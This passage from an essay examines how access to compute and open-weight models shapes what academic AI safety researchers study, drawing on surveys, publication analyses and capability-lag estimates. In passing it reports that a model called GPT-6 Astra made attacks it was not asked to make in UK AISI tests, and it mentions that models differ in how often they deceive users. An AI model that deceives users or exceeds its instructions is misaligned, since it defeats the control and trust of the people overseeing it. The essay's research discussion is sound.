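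A bounty can pay far more than a credit award, but it rewards finding a particular flaw, and the company chooses the target. An academic is more likely to want to know how often safeguards fail, for whom, and whether they are improving. Answering those questions would also require reporting failures that earn no reward. Participants in OpenAI's biological programme must also sign a non-disclosure agreement, which could prevent them from publishing their winning attack.

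## How far access shapes what academics study

One argument for public compute and model access is that the same academics would choose different safety questions if they had more access. A list of papers that used a public machine can't prove this, because the teams might have written the same papers on their own GPUs, or similar ones about smaller models.

Access to compute and models can change the mix of safety research in three ways. It makes some studies feasible, the wording of a call for proposals attracts work on the subjects it names, and free resources can bring in people who would otherwise have worked on something else. The claim that access shapes what academics study is mainly about feasibility. A call's wording may also change what a researcher chooses to study, but a cash grant with the same wording could do that without providing any compute. Newcomers change what the field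 produces even if existing researchers keep studying the same subjects.

A shortage of compute seems to affect the size of academics' experiments more often than their choice of subject, but lack of access to closed models rules out some subjects entirely.

None of the studies discussed here compares, over time, safety researchers who won access with similar researchers who did not. UKRI could make such a comparison, because it draws lots when it has too many good proposals for time on AIRR. Winners and losers should be alike on average, so a later difference in what they study would probably come from the computing time. Applicants have already chosen a question when they apply, so the comparison would have to cover their next projects. It might also include few safety researchers.

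### What academics can run on their own hardware

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Eighty-five per cent had no budget for cloud computing, and 66 per cent rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at 3 out of 5 or lower. Most said they would run more expensive experiments if they had the hardware. This directly supports the feasibility route, but the sample was small, and recruitment through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth may have attracted people with complaints. Respondents might also use better hardware to study the same questions on larger models rather than new questions.

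A newer survey, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. It questioned 229 first authors and analysed 5,889 conference papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks). The median accepted paper used four GPUs. However, only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs it used, and where the researchers could compare a paper with its author's own account, 46 per cent of authors had used more GPUs than they had published. Both surveys cover AI research in general, and they may already be out of date. In November 2026, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) still relied on a 2024 survey for its figures on academic hardware.

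Khandelwal and colleagues also timed single training steps on such hardware and estimated how long it would take to reproduce models from Pythia, an open model family. The largest Pythia model they tested has 6.9 billion parameters, the same number as the models in *Alignment Pretraining*.

| Pythia model | Days on 4 A100s | Days on 8 A100s | Days on 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 18 | 9 | 4 |
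| 2.8 billion | 71 | 35 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion | 170 | 77 | 32 |

A group with four A100s would need about 17 months to train three of the largest models one after another, but only 54 days for three of the smallest. It could therefore still study whether stories about badly behaved AI systems make a model behave badly, but only in small models, and the results might not hold for larger ones.

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita et al., 2024) found a similar pattern in a mid-2022 survey of American AI researchers, which received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Seventy-six per cent had at least sometimes revised a project in the previous two years because they lacked compute, but 43 per cent had never rejected one for that reason. Lack of compute therefore led more researchers to revise projects than to reject them, though more than half had rejected at least one. The survey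 took place before the release of ChatGPT, when fewer academics worked on large language models. Its sampling list had about 31,000 names, so if everyone on the list was contacted, fewer than 2 per cent replied.

Some universities have much more hardware than these surveys suggest. According to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, Harvard announced the purchase of 384 H100s in 2023, and Princeton and the University of Texas at Austin followed in 2024 with 300 and 600. Harvard's H100s could train the three new models for an experiment like *Alignment Pretraining* in under five days if nobody else were using them. If compute strongly determines what researchers study, safety researchers at these universities should study noticeably different questions from colleagues elsewhere. Comparing the two groups would be useful, although universities that can afford such clusters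 also attract different staff, which could itself explain a difference.

Waiting times may matter as much as the amount of compute. A NAIRR applicant can wait up to about 110 days for a decision and a working account, nearly as long as the median project in Hao and colleagues' survey, which took 123 days. A researcher with two good ideas will probably start with the one that runs on the laboratory's own GPUs, even if an allocation would eventually make the other possible.

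### How universities and companies divide the field

Academics' share of the most compute-intensive models has fallen. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined 650 notable models in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*. Among the quarter that used the most compute for their time, academic laboratories produced about 65 per cent in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, 16 came from companies alone and one from universities alone.

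They also compared 25 subfields of machine learning, covering about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021. Where terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" became 10 per cent more common in abstracts, the share of papers by purely academic teams fell by 1.73 per cent, and by 2.76 per cent in language modelling.

This is consistent with a lack of compute pushing academics out of a subject, but it could have other causes. Companies may enter a subfield because it has become profitable, bringing more GPUs and more company authors. The academic share would then fall even if no academic left. Academics who start working with a company are also no longer counted as purely academic, even though they study the same thing as before.

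In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) used 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences to look for causal evidence about who takes part in AI research. They found that large technology firms and elite universities increased their participation after the unexpected rise of deep learning in 2012. They attribute the widening gap between large firms and less prestigious universities to unequal access to compute. This finding is relevant to whether access could bring new people into research, but it is little evidence of which safety questions they would choose.

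Free computing time does not necessarily reach new people either. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* found that researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71 per cent of users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. These universities also employ many of the people who need such machines, so the figures don't prove that the programmes excluded anyone. But a new allocation will probably go mostly to people who already use public compute unless the funder recruits more widely, as UK AISI tried to do with the Alignment Project.

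*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of corporate and academic safety research. It covers 1,178 safety and reliability papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five leading AI companies and six American universities. The companies' influence, measured by citations, was greatest in model alignment and in testing and evaluation. Research on ethics and bias came mostly from universities. When Strauss and colleagues counted papers instead of citations, the companies' lead largely disappeared, except for Google DeepMind's.

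Compute could explain part of this division, since alignment studies often involve training large models, while a researcher can test a chatbot for bias with a few thousand queries. But Strauss and colleagues did not measure compute. They blame commercial incentives and an "ideology" of concern about existential risk, which they think spread from the companies to academic centres. A company has an obvious reason to publish less about bias in its own products. Their comparison is consistent with all of these explanations.

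Figures from Strauss and colleagues on neglected subjects suggest that a shortage of GPUs does not fully explain what academics study. They searched titles and abstracts for terms connected with medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and other areas where deployed systems could do harm. Only 6 per cent of the universities' papers on generative AI and 4 per cent of the companies' matched. The universities published 53 papers on medical uses and 16 on behavioural problems such as persuasion and sycophancy, while the companies published nine and six. Researchers can study many questions in these areas with only an API and a modest budget, so if hardware were the main obstacle, more academics would presumably have moved into them.

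The search terms must have missed some relevant papers, and the six universities are richer than most. Strauss and colleagues also argue that researchers lack records of how people use deployed systems and what goes wrong. More GPUs would not supply these records, and even METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data.

### Explanations other than access

The evidence is strongest for hiring. Gelles and colleagues asked respondents what they would do first if their latest project's budget doubled. Fifty-two per cent would hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth would buy compute. Ninety per cent rated specialised knowledge or skill as very or extremely important to their most significant project, compared with 52 per cent for large amounts of compute. Respondents also rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of people or data than for lack of compute.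 In a later article for AIhub, Gelles and colleagues said they had expected researchers to put compute above everything else.

However, compute and hiring are hard to separate. Among Gelles and colleagues' respondents, those who used more compute were more likely to consider compute an important reason to leave academia. Better access could therefore help a university keep people it struggles to replace. Asked what government should provide, 325 respondents chose grants and 268 chose compute, so many who preferred flexible money still wanted compute.

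A shortage of engineers can look like a shortage of GPUs. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that training on a large cluster requires specialists, while doctoral students often work alone or in small teams. In Khandelwal and colleagues' experiments, four A100s would take 41 days to train the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with ordinary settings, but 18 days with carefully chosen ones. Of 20 combinations of model and GPU type, nine ran only after tuning. An engineer could thus more than double what a group gets from the same hardware. Even so, only 148 of Gelles and colleagues' respondents wanted the government to provide technical staff, perhaps because they would rather choose their own.

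Publication incentives could also explain why academics choose some questions over others. One of Gelles and colleagues' respondents complained that reviewers often reject papers for "limited experiments" when the real problem is a lack of compute. This may happen in individual cases, but there's little sign of a large general effect. Hao and colleagues compared accepted papers at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, with 613 rejected or withdrawn ones. Accepted papers used more GPUs on average, but the distributions were very similar.

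*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about citations, using 13,921 papers on language processing from 2020 to 2025. Papers with more GPU capacity did better on several citation measures, but capacity explained little of the difference between papers. Both studies cover only completed papers, so they miss ideas that researchers abandoned. For example, a student who expects reviewers to demand a 70-billion-parameter model may drop the idea before running anything.

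Some academics prefer questions they can study without more compute. One respondent told Gelles and colleagues that more compute would be welcome, but that they were "intentionally choosing" projects that a lack of compute did not block. The respondent added that there were enough of these for several lifetimes. The respondent seems content, but compute has already influenced what they study. Someone who moved to such a subject years ago may no longer name compute as an obstacle, so surveys of current obstacles probably understate its long-term influence.

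Gelles and colleagues recognised this kind of self-selection, which would help explain why the heaviest users of compute worried most about getting enough of it. Safety researchers who train models on altered data are probably more like these heavy users than like the average respondent, so the survey's overall result that people matter more than machines may not hold for them.

### How far open-weight models close the gap

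Academics no longer need to train a large model to study one. Besiroglu and colleagues trace this change to models such as BERT, a language model whose parameters Google published in 2018. NeurIPS papers studying BERT or its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3 per cent of the conference's papers. This is some of the better evidence that access affects what academics study, because nobody outside Google could have studied BERT's internals without the release. BERT's popularity in practical work probably contributed to the increase too.

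Meta's open-weight Llama models later played a similar role, and were the most widely used models in the papers that Hao and colleagues analysed, ahead of OpenAI's GPT models. But availability alone doesn't determine what people study. In their survey, NDIF's developers found that interpretability researchers often stayed with much weaker models after better open ones appeared.

Many ordinary grants can now cover behavioural research through APIs. A group doing this work may need more evaluators or better test questions before it needs more compute.

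Open models are also fairly close to the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models had been four months behind on average since January. Using an index that combines many capability tests, Epoch took the best open model on each day and found the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5.1 from November 2025 (149.7) and GPT-5.2 from December (153.7).

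Other tests and stricter definitions give longer lags:

| Comparison | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Overall capability, if a statistically close score counts as catching up | 4 months |
| Overall capability, if the open model must score higher | 6 months |
| Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |

The last two results come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page in the autumn of 2026. Epoch acknowledges that the May estimate probably understates the overall lag, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies do not release all their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compared public and private tests and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. The newsletter Interconnects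 adds that Epoch's index tests models in simple, standardised setups, without the coding tools that developers train them to use. This matters for safety research on AI agents, whose behaviour may depend heavily on those tools.

The median project in Hao and colleagues' survey takes about four months. If Epoch's lower estimate is right and open models trail closed ones by only four months, then by the end of a typical project open models roughly match the closed models that led at its start. That lag is short enough for much of the research on methods, such as training models to resist tampering or testing whether one model can supervise another.

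A lag of this length is more of a problem for research on a particular new model. If a behaviour first appears in a closed model, academics might wait four months for an open model of similar ability, then spend another four studying it. By then the closed model may have several successors. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 and GPT-5.5 seven weeks later.

Equally capable models can differ in how often they deceive users or exceed their instructions, so an open model may not show the behaviour that academics want to study in a closed one. In UK AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra made attacks that it had not been asked to make. An equally capable open model might do so more often, less often or never, so academics could not use it to explain Astra's result. Open weights also don't let academics test a company's own filters, examine its models before launch or see how customers use them.

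The largest open models are also too big for most academic hardware. A group with four GPUs that wants to study the internals of the full DeepSeek-R1 has to compress the model heavily or find a larger machine. Public compute and NDIF can help here because the group can get the model but lacks the memory to run it.

### Whether more compute would narrow academic research

The opposite worry is that plentiful compute would draw academics into work that companies already do and away from theory. Eight of the researchers who answered an open-ended question from Gelles and colleagues doubted that the government should provide large amounts of compute. One thought that "a ton of research" could take place at much smaller scales. Another observed that few people had tried to understand why compute-heavy research had driven so much progress, which is partly a theoretical question. Gelles and colleagues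 warn that researchers who already use a great deal of compute may be the most eager to apply for more, so a general offer could widen the gap between them and other researchers.

*Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) warns that research on local or regional problems may miss out on funding if it does not match the interests of better-equipped laboratories. Theorists could also miss out if funders came to treat a large experiment as a sign of serious work.

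Khandelwal and colleagues argue, by contrast, that research would become more varied if many small groups could run controlled training experiments. Their example is CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021 that learned to connect images with text. Researchers at first credited much of its success to its training objective. Three years after the model came out, more careful experiments showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought. Small groups with more compute might have found the mistake sooner. According to FedScoop, Ellen Zegura's case for broad access at NSF also rests partly on giving "newer or disruptive ideas" more of a chance.

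CLIP also suggests that overlap with companies' work can be useful. Academics who repeat a company's alignment experiment may find that the company's explanation is wrong, and they have less reason than the company to withhold that finding. Overlap is wasteful when academics spend months building a slightly worse version of something a company has already built and tested properly.

Besiroglu and colleagues support public compute but want funders to direct it to work that companies are likely to neglect, including interpretability, safety, robustness, uncertain exploratory research, and open models for problems with little commercial value. This would reduce duplication, but funders would have to predict what companies will neglect. Companies already have the most influence in alignment by Strauss and colleagues' citation measure, so applying the rule strictly could exclude some of the research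 that safety funders most want academics to do.

The programmes provide only limited evidence that public compute displaces theoretical research. The Alignment Project funded theorists, but it offered cash as well as computing credits. An offer of GPU-hours alone might attract different researchers. It would do theorists little direct harm, since they could ignore it, unless the money came from the budget that pays their salaries.
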